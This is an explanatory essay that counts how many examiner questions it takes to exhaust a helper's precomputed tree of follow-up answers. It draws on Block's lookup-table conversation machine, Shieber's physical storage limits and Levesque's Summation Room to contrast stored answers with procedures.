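# How many probes defeat a precomputed tree of anticipated follow-up answers

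## The examiner, the helper and the two basic counts

An oral examination tests whether a person understands a piece of work by questioning them about it. Universities require one for a doctorate, and some programming teachers have returned to it because language models can now write students' code. An AI system can be questioned about its own output in the same way. The answers are evidence of understanding only if the examinee had to work them out. If someone predicted the questions and supplied the answers beforehand, a fluent performance mostly shows how good the preparation was. Finding how many questions it takes for the examinee to run out of prepared answers is a counting problem, most of which needs only school algebra.

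Suppose an agent, human or artificial, submits a program that finds a name in an alphabetical list. The program looks at the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target name, and repeats. The *examiner* asks the agent, called the *examinee*, questions about why this works and decides whether it passes. The examinee may understand the method, or a *helper* may have coached it. The helper can guess the questions in advance but cannot hear them when the examiner asks them. Armstrong (2017), in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, imposes the same restriction on an AI that prepares a person for an exam. The AI must not know the question beforehand or advise on the answer afterwards, "or the whole setup falls apart".

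Each question the examiner asks is a *probe*. A *follow-up* is a probe whose content depends on what has been said before it, and examiners trust follow-ups most. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, describes ten-minute defences in which physics students explain simulations they wrote with AI assistance. A student can paste the code into an AI agent the night before and rehearse fluent answers. Engelhardt argues that the student cannot rehearse live questioning in which each question depends on the last answer. This is only partly true, because a competent helper would think of one of Engelhardt's own examples, "if I doubled the mass, which plots change?", and could add the reply to the store. Follow-ups defeat preparation when the helper fails to foresee them or when there are too many to store.

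A helper who prepares for follow-ups needs an *answer tree*, a store of prepared answers in which each answer leads to answers for the questions that may come next. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, draws such a tree for a conversation machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. At the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for every message the judge might type, but at the machine's turns it has only one, because one sensible reply is enough. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of different questions that may come next at a given point. The *depth*, d, is the number of successive questions along one line of dialogue. *Coverage*, c, is the probability that the examiner's next question has a suitable stored answer, and it matters because most real stores have gaps.

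### The storage count

Take a helper who wants no gaps at all. If the examiner can open with any of b questions, the helper writes b answers. Each opening may lead to b follow-ups, which makes b × b second answers, and each of those may lead to b more. A complete tree of depth d therefore holds

b + b² + b³ + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

answers. With 20 possible questions at every point and five questions in a row, the levels hold 20, 400, 8,000, 160,000 and 3,200,000 answers, or 3,368,420 in all. The last level alone makes up 95% of the work. The formula counts answers and ignores their length, which does little harm: as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the number of stored responses grows exponentially with the length of a conversation while the content of each response grows only linearly.

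Because the last level holds most of the answers, a store of M answers reaches a depth of about log M / log b, where b is the branching factor. At a branching factor of 20, a million answers give a depth of 4.6, which means four complete levels and part of a fifth. A billion answers give 6.9, so the helper gains two more complete levels for a thousand times the labour. The examiner can offset that gain by asking two or three more questions. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, relies on the same relation when he requires an examinee to pass conversations at least as long as the logarithm of its storage capacity.

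Depth affects the tree's size more than the branching factor does. Doubling the branching factor from 20 to 40 makes the five-question tree about 31 times larger, while doubling the depth from five to ten makes it 3.2 million times larger.

### The sampling count

If the helper's store is incomplete and the examiner chooses questions at random, without knowing where the gaps are, the examinee gets through the first probe with probability c. If the probes are independent, the examinee gets through k of them with probability c^k. This is the *survival probability*, the chance that a coached examinee gets through the whole examination undetected. To reduce it to 1% or less, the examiner needs log 0.01 / log c probes, rounded up.

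| Coverage | Survival after 3 probes | Survival after 10 probes | Probes needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 44 |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 90 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 459 |

At high coverage, the last column is close to 4.6 divided by the share of questions the helper missed, so halving that share roughly doubles the number of questions the examiner must ask.

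*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) defines a subject by a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions and a function that scores each answer from 0 (ridiculous) to 1. To understand the subject, an agent must reach a passing average (0.7, for example), and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer must not exceed some very small p. The chance of n random questions without a ridiculous answer is (1 − p)^n, which is c^k with 1 − p in place of coverage. For an agent to have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, p has to be about 0.0005. As Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge, an examiner needs a very large sample to establish that a rate is this low.

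The proposed remedy is to ask for explanations, since an explained answer implies answers to many similar, unasked questions. An examinee who says that the discarded half of a list cannot contain the name because the list is in order has made a claim about every ordered list. But a helper can store that explanation as easily as any other answer, so the examiner gains from it only by working out one of its consequences and asking about that.

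*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) gives one example of a realistic *probe budget*, the number of probes an examiner can ask. It reports on an AI examiner that questioned 247 operating systems students about programs they had submitted. Each sitting consisted of three questions in 16 minutes, and each exercise drew on between 20 and 43 topics. With three probes, survival falls to 1% only if coverage is below about 22%. An examination this short therefore has to rely on varied questions to keep coverage low, and this one is designed to vary them. The topics contain no question text. The examiner writes each question during the sitting from specific lines of the student's code, and it may ask why the student made a choice or what the program would do with a different input. Sarne and colleagues argue that a prepared explanation of what the code does is unlikely to cover such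 questions. That is plausible, but they infer it from the design and not from measured coverage.

Coverage also has a floor, because an examinee without a stored answer can guess. If the examiner asks yes-or-no questions and the answer is "no" 99% of the time, the helper can just tell the examinee to always say "no". Armstrong prevents this by including the negation of every question in the pool, so that exactly half the answers are "yes". Even then, a pure guesser has 50% coverage, and a helper who has prepared half the questions raises it to 75%. The examiner then needs 17 probes to cut the examinee's chance of answering them all correctly to 1% or less, whereas 7 would be enough if every unprepared question exposed the examinee.

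### Why follow-ups multiply the list

The storage count reaches millions after five questions, while under the sampling count an examinee with a modest list can survive dozens of questions. The results differ because only the storage count is for questions whose right answers depend on what came before.

In the example of the program that searches a list of names, the examiner might ask any of 20 questions about the program and then any of 20 about something unrelated, such as how the examinee tested it. Forty stored answers cover every combination, because the second reply doesn't depend on the first question. Suppose instead that the examiner reads out one of 20 lists of seven names and asks which name the program looks at first, then crosses out two names, in any of 20 ways, and asks again. The second reply now depends on both the list and the names crossed out, so the helper needs 20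 answers for the first round and 400 for the second. McDermott makes the same point by describing how a program would look up each reply using the whole sequence of questions so far. The lookup doesn't need to include the examinee's earlier replies, since the questions already determine them.

Many adaptive examinations lack this property. In the system that Sarne and colleagues built, a strong answer makes the next question harder and a weak answer makes it easier. A complete tree over 43 topics and three questions would hold 81,399 answers. A helper would hardly ever need it, because the right answer to a question about one line of code is mostly the same whichever line came up before. Preparing the 43 topics well, each in its various wordings, would cover most of the examination. The number of answers to prepare multiplies when a question builds on material the examiner has just introduced.

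The examiner also has to be unpredictable. If the helper knows exactly which follow-up each reply provokes, the helper can choose all the replies in advance and store only d answers for an examination of d questions. The roles are reversed in property testing, where an algorithm inspects a few entries of a huge object to decide whether the object has some property. The questioner follows a fixed rule, but the replies are unknown. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, note that r^q questions fixed in advance can replace q adaptive ones when each reply can take r values. For yes-or-no replies, *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) gives the total as 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^q − 1, so five adaptive questions become 31 fixed ones. In both settings, the growth is exponential because the planner cannot foresee what the other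 side will say.

Both counts can be worked out for a tree with gaps. Suppose 20 questions are equally likely at every point and the helper prepares for 18 of them. Coverage is 90%, and the examinee survives five questions with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. The store holds 2,000,718 answers, which is also 59% of the complete tree, so the gaps reduce the helper's work and the examinee's chance of survival by about 41% each. The helper needs far fewer answers when the examiner favours certain questions. If three of the 20 questions make up 90% of what the examiner asks, a tree with three branches at each point gives the same 59% survival with 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 answers.

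Armstrong's *The flawed Turing test* describes such an examiner. A school inspector is impressed by pupils who can discuss the French Revolution, answer quickly on prime numbers and play passable Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal had expected these questions, which hardly vary from visit to visit, and that the school had taught nothing else for three years. Being free to ask about anything helped the inspector very little, because the inspector asked only the expected questions.

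### What the counts assume

Both formulas assume that the examiner recognises every wrong answer. If the examiner notices only half of them, 90% coverage is effectively 95%, and the number of probes needed to reach 1% rises from 44 to 90. The formulas also assume that an honest solver never makes a mistake. If a single error meant failure, a solver who gets one answer in 50 wrong would fail a 44-probe examination more often than not.

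Independence matters especially for the sampling count. Suppose the helper has fully prepared nine of ten topics. If the examiner picks one topic at random and stays on it, the helper has a 90% chance of surviving however many questions follow, because all the gaps are in the one unprepared topic. Spreading the probes helps the examiner. With a pool of 20 questions, 18 of them prepared, an examiner who never repeats a question needs 18 probes to reduce survival to 1%, instead of the 44 needed with independent draws.

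The definition of the helper rules out a *live relay*, in which someone else hears the questions and supplies answers during the examination. Neither count applies to a relay, because nobody has to foresee the questions. Both counts also depend on the helper handing over finished answers. A *stored procedure*, a compact method for working out answers, can replace an entire tree. For example, an examinee who has learned to pick out the middle name of whatever list remains needs none of the 420 entries about lists and crossings-out.

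## Block's conversation machine: how large a complete answer tree is

With unlimited time and storage, a helper could prepare an answer to every question an examiner might ask. This extreme case comes from arguments about the *Turing Test*, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that someone could in principle choose a reply to every possible input in advance and store all the replies in a machine. Such a machine would pass the test, but few people would say it was thinking. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the argument to this remark. Ned Block turned the idea into a detailed design in 1981.

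### The list and the tree

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words. He imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep that side's replies convincing, they write them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

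When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations in this list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth. Here the judge is the examiner, the machine is the examinee and the programmers are the helper.

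Block then describes a smaller version, a tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Suppose the judge can ask any of 20 questions at every point, and each question has ten sensible replies. The list contains all (20 × 10)^5, or 320 billion, sensible conversations of five questions. The tree contains only 20^5, or 3.2 million, and it stores an opening shared by several conversations only once.

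The helper loses very little by settling on one reply. As McDermott notes, the machine will repeat itself word for word if two judges ask the same questions, so the judges must not compare notes before they decide. The test also needs a time limit fixed in advance, because a finite table cannot cover a conversation of unlimited length.

Block's tree covers 100% of the inputs a judge could type, by construction. When a commenter on an internet forum doubted that the programmers could anticipate every idea a judge might bring up, Block, posting as NedBlock (2010), replied that they don't have to think of the ideas. They answer every sequence of letters and spaces that a judge could type in the time remaining, and some of those sequences will describe a laser, or a device that breaks the laws of physics. Random questioning cannot expose such an examinee because the tree has no gaps, so the only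 limit on the helper is the size of the store.

### What Block used the machine to show

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine has that capacity because, unlike a two-way radio, it works without anyone hearing the questions and thinking up replies. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun and stored it. Block adds that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because looking up entries is such elementary processing. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

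*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* expresses a similar judgement as a ratio. It divides the logarithm of the number of different inputs a system can handle by the number of bits the system occupies. A table needs a separate entry for each input, so its ratio falls towards zero as the table grows.

McDermott rejects Block's conclusion. Software tools often speed up a program by replacing a loop with written-out copies of its steps. If an intelligent program only had to converse for an hour, a long series of such changes could in principle turn it into a table like Block's. McDermott sees no step at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he thinks the table could have whatever mental states the program had. This disagreement doesn't affect how many entries the table needs.

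### How many entries the tree needs

Block bases a rough figure on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense and that an hour's conversation uses 100 sentences. The list then contains (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. If the two sides take turns, the machine's 50 sentences add no branches to the tree, so the figure falls to 10^750, which is still far more than the number of particles.

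McDermott's count starts from the keyboard. He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters. With 94 visible characters and the space, there are 95^500, or about 7.3 × 10^988, possible messages. Almost all of them are gibberish, so McDermott adds some rules:

- The message consists mainly of words from a list of the 10,000 most common.
- It may also contain invented words, such as names, with up to 40 characters in all.
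- The total is at most 85 words.
- Up to ten punctuation characters may appear directly before or after words.

By his "extremely crude" estimate, about 3.3 × 10^367 messages remain. The common words account for most of the exponent, since choosing 85 words freely from 10,000 gives 10^340 combinations.

For comparison, McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. According to Shieber, storing information at any smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The observable universe is therefore too small to hold even the replies to the judge's first message.

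For a conversation of 50 exchanges, McDermott gives a total of about 10^17,500 nodes. His own figure of about 10^367 for one message leads to a larger total, about 10^18,350, but a helper could not build either tree. Keeping track of the current place in the tree is much easier. McDermott estimates that it takes about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, and the larger total would raise this only to about 61,000 bits.

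The number of branches also depends on which differences between questions the machine can detect. McDermott imagines a judge who types "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and asks which was which. A tree that handled this would need a separate branch for every possible typing rhythm. McDermott avoids this by having the machine receive each message as a single block. The timing of replies still matters, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Each stored reply therefore includes a schedule for typing its characters, which makes the entries longer but does not increase their number.

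All these tables are enormous but finite, and a computer can in principle look up an entry in any finite table. The objection to Block's machine therefore has to be about resources, not about whether conversation can be computed. Resources run out because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

### How long a conversation the universe could store

Shieber asks how long a conversation a complete tree could cover if it filled the universe, and calls this length the *critical Turing Test length*. At one bit per Planck-sized cube, a cubic metre holds about 10^105 bits. He puts the volume of the universe at no more than 10^79 cubic metres, which gives 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200 to be generous.

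Each bit of information in the examiner's questions doubles the number of conversations the tree has to cover. After n bits there are 2^n conversations, so a store of 10^200 bits runs out when n reaches log₂ 10^200, which Shieber rounds to about 670. Written English carries about one bit per character, or five bits per word, because much of it is predictable. The store therefore runs out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at 200 words a minute.

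Five bits per word is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely ones. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* allows any of 10,000 words at each point, so a conversation of 100 words needs 10^400 entries. On that basis, 10^200 entries would cover conversations of only 50 words. Shieber's estimate favours the helper because it leaves out possible but very unlikely conversations.

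Even a huge error in the estimated storage capacity would change the result very little. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, which is 1,000 orders of magnitude more than Shieber assumes, the critical length would be about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. Shieber also cites work in quantum gravity suggesting that the real capacity is nearer 10^120 bits, which would run out after about 80 words.

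In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes into account the time a signal needs to travel through the store. The formula for the longest test is

t = log₂(αr³) / (kβ)

where r is the radius of the store, α converts r³ into a number of bits, and β is the rate at which speech carries information. Five bits per word at 200 words a minute makes β equal to 16.67 bits per second. With k = 1, the formula gives the length of the whole test. With larger values, it gives the time available for each one-way trip if k trips have to fit into the test.

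Take a spherical store one mile in radius that holds a terabit (10^12 bits) in every cubic centimetre. One mile is 160,934 centimetres, so the calculation goes as follows:

- Volume: (4π/3) × 160,934³ ≈ 1.75 × 10^16 cubic centimetres
- Capacity: 1.75 × 10^16 × 10^12 = 1.75 × 10^28 bits
- Information in the questions: log₂(1.75 × 10^28) ≈ 93.8 bits
- Longest test: 93.8 / 16.67 ≈ 5.6 seconds

This is enough time for the examiner to say about 19 words.

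Most of a store the size of the universe would be billions of light-years away, too far for a reply to arrive before the test ended. A smaller store could reply sooner but would hold less. If the test has to leave time for one signal to reach the edge of the store and return, the best radius is 13.46 light-seconds, and the longest test is about 27 seconds, the time light takes to make the round trip.

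| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Whole universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| Universe ten times older, ignoring travel time | 37.2 seconds |
| Best radius, with time for one round trip | 26.9 seconds |
| Best radius, with time for 100 round trips | 25.7 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

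Every row except the last assumes one bit per Planck-sized cube. If capacity depends on a store's surface area, as the work in quantum gravity suggests, the best radius gives about 18 seconds.

Shieber concludes that such a short test would not count as a Turing Test at all. His blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* puts the limit at no more than "a few seconds". That fits the store with a one-mile radius and a density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, but the limits from physics alone are between 18 and 27 seconds.

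These times cover only the examiner's side of the conversation, because the tree has only one reply to each question. If each side talks for half the time, the conversation can last twice as long. The times also apply only to a tree with no gaps, which is why Shieber combines the calculation with an argument about random sampling.

### Block's replies

Block anticipated the objection about size. His main reply is that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the definition of intelligence he is attacking. This defends his philosophical argument but doesn't help anyone who has to build the store.

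Block suggests that the machine might still be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, he argues, the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that the limit based on surface area holds no matter how finely matter can be divided.

Block's more practical suggestions would shrink the tree. One is to restrict the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words. Choosing freely from 850 words instead of 10,000 reduces the number of 100-word conversations from 10^400 to about 10^293, and lets a store of any given size cover conversations about 37% longer. Another is to aim for an ordinary human performance, since people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A machine could then combine a fairly small number of trees with a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. ELIZA looked for key words,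 so a remark about the user's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

Block concedes that such tricks "merely postpone, but do not avoid the inevitable combinatorial explosion". He thinks they might postpone it long enough to imitate human conversation, but he gives no figures. McDermott replies that nobody has produced an almost exhaustive program of this kind, and that "tricks" could mean any programming technique. A program that handles grammar, meaning and changes of topic no longer shows that a trivial program can pass.

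Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last, so a judge could defeat them by choosing the length at random. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. He also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tree during the test and never see the questions. The tree would grow forever unless they could discard the branches that the conversation had bypassed, and they couldn't identify those branches without knowing what the judge had asked.

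McDermott uses a similar case to argue that there is no clear line between a live performance and a recording. He imagines a crowd of actors who record replies two questions ahead of the judge, then three, and so on until they have recorded the whole tree before the test begins.

Actors who hear each question need to prepare far fewer replies, however, than a helper who cannot hear anything. With 20 possible questions at each point, the actors can stay two levels ahead by preparing 420 replies at the start and 400 more after each of the first eight questions, for a total of 3,620 in a ten-question test. The helper needs the complete tree, which has about 10.8 trillion replies.

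Block's last reply on this subject addresses a revised definition of intelligence as responding sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The definition draws on the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. Block asks whether "avert" means to avoid the explosion altogether or only to postpone it for long enough. If postponing is enough, some version of his machine may qualify as intelligent, but if complete avoidance is necessary, people may fail to qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone the explosion. Postponement is what matters to an examiner, since a helper's stored answers only need to last until the final question.

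Block also argues that some machines avoid the explosion without being clearly intelligent. One example is a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a year of conversation would need no more equipment than an hour. Shieber reports that Block has since said this part of his argument goes too far. Still, the example shows why a long examination can rule out a stored tree without proving that the examinee understands.

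### Paying for situations instead of paths

The calculations so far count every sequence of questions separately. Different sequences often call for the same answers to any later questions, and a helper can store those answers once.

In McDermott's example, a judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that a question about it will follow. The judge could have said Fred or Michio instead. A complete tree needs a separate branch for each name, although the branches are identical except for the name. A programmer can merge them by saving the name in a *register* (a storage location) and leaving a blank in the reply for the machine to fill in.

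Branches can also merge without a register. Take the program that searches a list by looking at the middle name. Suppose the examiner starts with seven names and crosses out two at a time until one is left, asking at each stage which name the program would look at first. There are 21 ways to cross out the first pair, 10 for the second and three for the third. A helper who prepares separate answers for every sequence needs 1 + 21 + 210 + 630 = 862 answers. But the right answer depends only on which names remain, not on the order in which the others were crossed out. There are only 1 + 21 + 35 + 7 = 64 possible sets of remaining names, so 64 answers are enough.

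The saving is even greater when earlier questions stop mattering. If there are 20 possible questions and each answer depends only on the current question and the one before it, 420 answers (20 for the opening and 400 for all later turns) are enough for an examination of any length. The helper has to prepare one answer for each situation that calls for a different answer, and there may be far fewer of these situations than paths that lead to them.

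Merging weakens Shieber's argument as well as McDermott's count. Shieber's formula assumes that every bit of what the examiner says creates a new situation. If only one bit in five affects any later answer, the terabit-density store one mile in radius lasts 28 seconds instead of 5.6. If early remarks stop affecting later answers, it can last indefinitely.

McDermott doubts that registers and similar devices could make a serious difference to a tree of 10^17,500 nodes. This seems right for registers alone, because even if they dealt with every invented name, 10^340 possible messages made of common words would remain. Most of those messages are nonsense and could share a reply such as "What do you mean?", but the machine would first have to recognise them as nonsense. A program that merges branches on that scale has to work out which differences between messages matter, which is much more than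 looking up answers.

### A helper with ten trillion answers

A real helper has far less storage than the universe, and a real examiner has far fewer than 10^367 sensible questions to choose from. Suppose the helper can store 10^13 answers and the examiner can ask any of 10,000 questions at each turn. At 100 bytes each, the answers take up a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes. A system writing a million answers a second would need about 116 days to fill that storage.

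If every answer depends on the whole sequence of questions so far, this store lasts for log 10^13 / log 10^4 = 3.25 turns. Three complete levels use about 10^12 answers, which leaves nine trillion for a fourth level that needs 10^16. If all the questions are equally likely, the examinee therefore has about a 0.09% chance of having an answer to the fourth. A pure table cannot answer a question it has no entry for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12.

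The same store lasts much longer if the questions are less closely connected. When each answer depends only on the current question and the one before it, the helper needs about 10^8 answers, however long the examination is. When each answer depends on the two previous questions, the helper needs about 10^12, which still fits. With three previous questions, it needs about 10^16, a thousand times more than it can store, so the examiner can exhaust the store only with questions whose answers depend on at least the three before them.

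## Levesque's Summation Room: a table of answers against a procedure

An examiner can make an answer depend on many earlier choices without any dialogue by packing them all into one long question. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Levesque (2009) imagines a person who does not know how to add, sitting in a room with a book. Someone passes in a sheet of paper listing twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the total. Levesque calls this the *Summation Room* and asks what sort of book would let the person do this.

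Levesque's room is a reply to the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Levesque objects that nobody knows what such a rule book would contain, so nobody can judge what a person would learn by memorising it. He therefore considers a rule book for producing sums, which is much easier to examine.

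### One question that no table can cover

*Book A* has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on, then copies out the total printed at the twentieth level. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer.

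Book A is an answer tree with a branching factor of 10^10 and a depth of 20, with answers only at the last level. It needs (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Levesque generously puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, but each atom would still have to hold 10^100 numbers. Yet the question fits on one page. Its 200 digits carry about 664 bits, close to the 670 at which Shieber's universe-sized store is full. Each digit the examiner adds makes the table ten times larger, so a longer question enlarges the table just as a deeper dialogue does.

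If the helper stores only 10^20 of the totals, which Levesque considers the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance that a random list is among them is 10^20 / 10^200, or 1 in 10^180, so one probe is enough. The examinee would do better to guess. If leading zeros are allowed, the most likely total of twenty random ten-digit numbers is 99,999,999,990, and an examinee who always gives that answer is right about once in 32 billion attempts.

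These figures depend on the examiner choosing digits at random. An examiner who used only whole billions would have ten choices for each number, from 0 to 9 billion. That makes 10^20 possible lists, and the store could hold the total for each.

A table could also barely hold the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, because there are only 10^20 pairs. At five bytes per sum, the table would fill 500 exabytes. Levesque mentions that one exabyte was apparently more than Google was using at the time. A helper who can store ten trillion answers could cover every pair of six-digit numbers (10^12 sums) but not every pair of seven-digit numbers (10^14).

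The helper can shrink Book A by merging entries that differ only in the order of the numbers, since order doesn't affect the total. This reduces the table by a factor of up to 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, but still leaves more than 10^181 entries. The table can be made far smaller by listing single additions, because only the running total matters partway down the list. With about 1.9 × 10^11 possible running totals and 10^10 possible next numbers, 1.9 × 10^21 entries cover every step. This smaller table no longer lists answers to the examiner's question, so the examinee has to follow a procedure, working through the list one number at a time.

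### Books that could exist

*Book B* begins with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits. The rest consists of four short procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add one digit to a three-digit number, using three look-ups. To add 7 to 158, look up 7 and 8 to get 15, and keep the 5. Look up the carried 1 and the 5 to get 06, and keep the 6. Look up the carried 0 and the 1 to get 01, and keep the 1. The result is 165.
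3. Repeat this down a column of twenty digits, keeping a running total.
4. Start with the right-hand column and write down the last digit of its total. Carry the other two digits into the next column, and continue to the left. Write out the last column's total in full.

Levesque describes the result as more like a pamphlet than a book, and easy to memorise. *Book C* comes with a device that stores all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers. The person starts from zero and uses the device to add each number on the list to the running total. Each time, they keep the last ten digits as the new total and note the eleventh digit separately. After twenty look-ups, the running total gives the last ten digits of the answer. Another page of instructions explains how to get the first two digits. *Book D* works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time.

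| Book | Stored sums | Look-ups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | 1 |
| C | 10^20 | 20, plus the carried digits |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque treats Books B, C and D as the same method in bases 10, 10^10 and 100. In binary, the table would need only four entries.

Most people also calculate by combining memorised answers with a procedure. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child who knows 7 × 8 by heart but multiplies 771 by 81 in several steps. If the child had memorised all of the about 980,000 products of two- and three-digit numbers, they could recall this answer too.

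### From "too large for a table" to "must be adding"

Levesque argues that Book A is impossible and also that anyone who reliably produces these totals must be adding. He reasons that since the person cannot look up the answer, they have to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He counts any such method as addition, however bizarre, if it uses no other source of information and works for any list or could easily be adapted to do so. This rules out a calculator or a phone call but allows pencil and paper, and even a memory aid as large as Book C's.

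He compares an odd method of adding with a method of multiplying published in 1962, whose steps look unfamiliar but are still multiplication. The school method takes about n² operations to multiply two n-digit numbers, and the 1962 method takes about n^1.585. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 57,000 operations instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

The size of the table supports only the first step of this argument. A computer could also find the total without looking it up or taking the numbers apart, by counting up to it one unit at a time. At a billion counts a second, it would finish in under four minutes. Most people would probably call that addition too, which suggests that Levesque's conclusion depends mainly on a broad definition of addition. If every general procedure for producing totals is addition, anyone who uses one is adding, but that tells us little about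 what else they know.

Levesque also has to explain why Book B counts as addition and Book A does not. He answers that "we are extending a courtesy" to the person with Book B, who strictly speaking can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The courtesy is reasonable because anyone can see how to adapt Book B to other lists, perhaps with one more page, while Book A has a fixed number of pages and offers no way to go further. Levesque would therefore not say that someone who had memorised all 10^20 two-number sums, and used them only to answer two-number questions, knew how to add. The size of the table cannot be what separates Book A from Book B, because Book C's table is enormous.

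Šekrst and Skansi similarly distinguish programs that merely "compute" from those that "solve" a problem. They expect a solution to be elegant, efficient and self-sufficient. These qualities are harder to test than whether a method extends to new cases.

The courtesy can be challenged, because seeing how to adapt Book B is different from having memorised it. The book has no instructions for a twenty-first number, but someone who understood the method would carry on down the column. They would also realise that three digits are enough for the running total of up to 100 numbers, since a column plus its carry can reach 999 at most, and that a longer list may need a fourth. An examiner could therefore test whether the examinee can adapt the method by giving them 101 numbers. The test stops working once the helper supplies a version of Book B that handles lists of any length.

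Books A and C are also closer than their classification suggests. Book A contains every two-number sum, in the entries where the other eighteen numbers are zero. A person who had Book A and learned Book C's instructions could add a list of any length. By Levesque's standard, someone with only Book A cannot add, but would be able to after learning a few pages of instructions.

Levesque extends the argument to Searle's room. He asks why, if nobody can fake a 12-character reply to a 200-character message, an unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be easier to fake. One reason is that a speaker can change the subject or choose among many acceptable replies, whereas a list of numbers has only one correct total. Levesque acknowledges that limited conversations are easy to fake. Someone who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. His claim is about conversations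 that are cooperative, unrestricted and as long as necessary, and few examinations meet all three conditions.

### What a method does for the helper

A list of finished answers would need 10^200 entries, so the helper cannot have prepared one. The helper could still have taught the examinee a method. If the examiner doubles the question to forty numbers, Book A grows from 10^200 entries to 10^400, while Book B, adapted to the longer list, needs 1,200 look-ups instead of 600.

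Asking more questions doesn't help either, because a correct general method answers any random probe correctly. The helper only has to foresee what kind of question the examiner will ask. Follow-ups of the same kind fail for the same reason.

Someone worked out every total in Book A before the examination, but an examinee using Book B has to work out each total during it. If there is no live relay, correct answers to long, unpredictable sums are therefore strong evidence that the examinee can carry out a method for adding, but much weaker evidence that the examinee knows why the method works.

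### Whether following the method is understanding

In Levesque's view, a person who memorises Book B knows how to add, even if they have never heard of addition and the book disguises the digits as unfamiliar symbols. They may just not realise that what they know is addition. He compares them to Bob, who can speak Alice's first language, French, without knowing that it is her first language.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) presents a 1991 debate between Larry Hauser and Rapaport about a similar case. Hauser argues that a pocket calculator thinks because it calculates and calculating is thinking. To the objection that the machine only seems to calculate, he replies that a person could follow its procedure by hand and would then be calculating.

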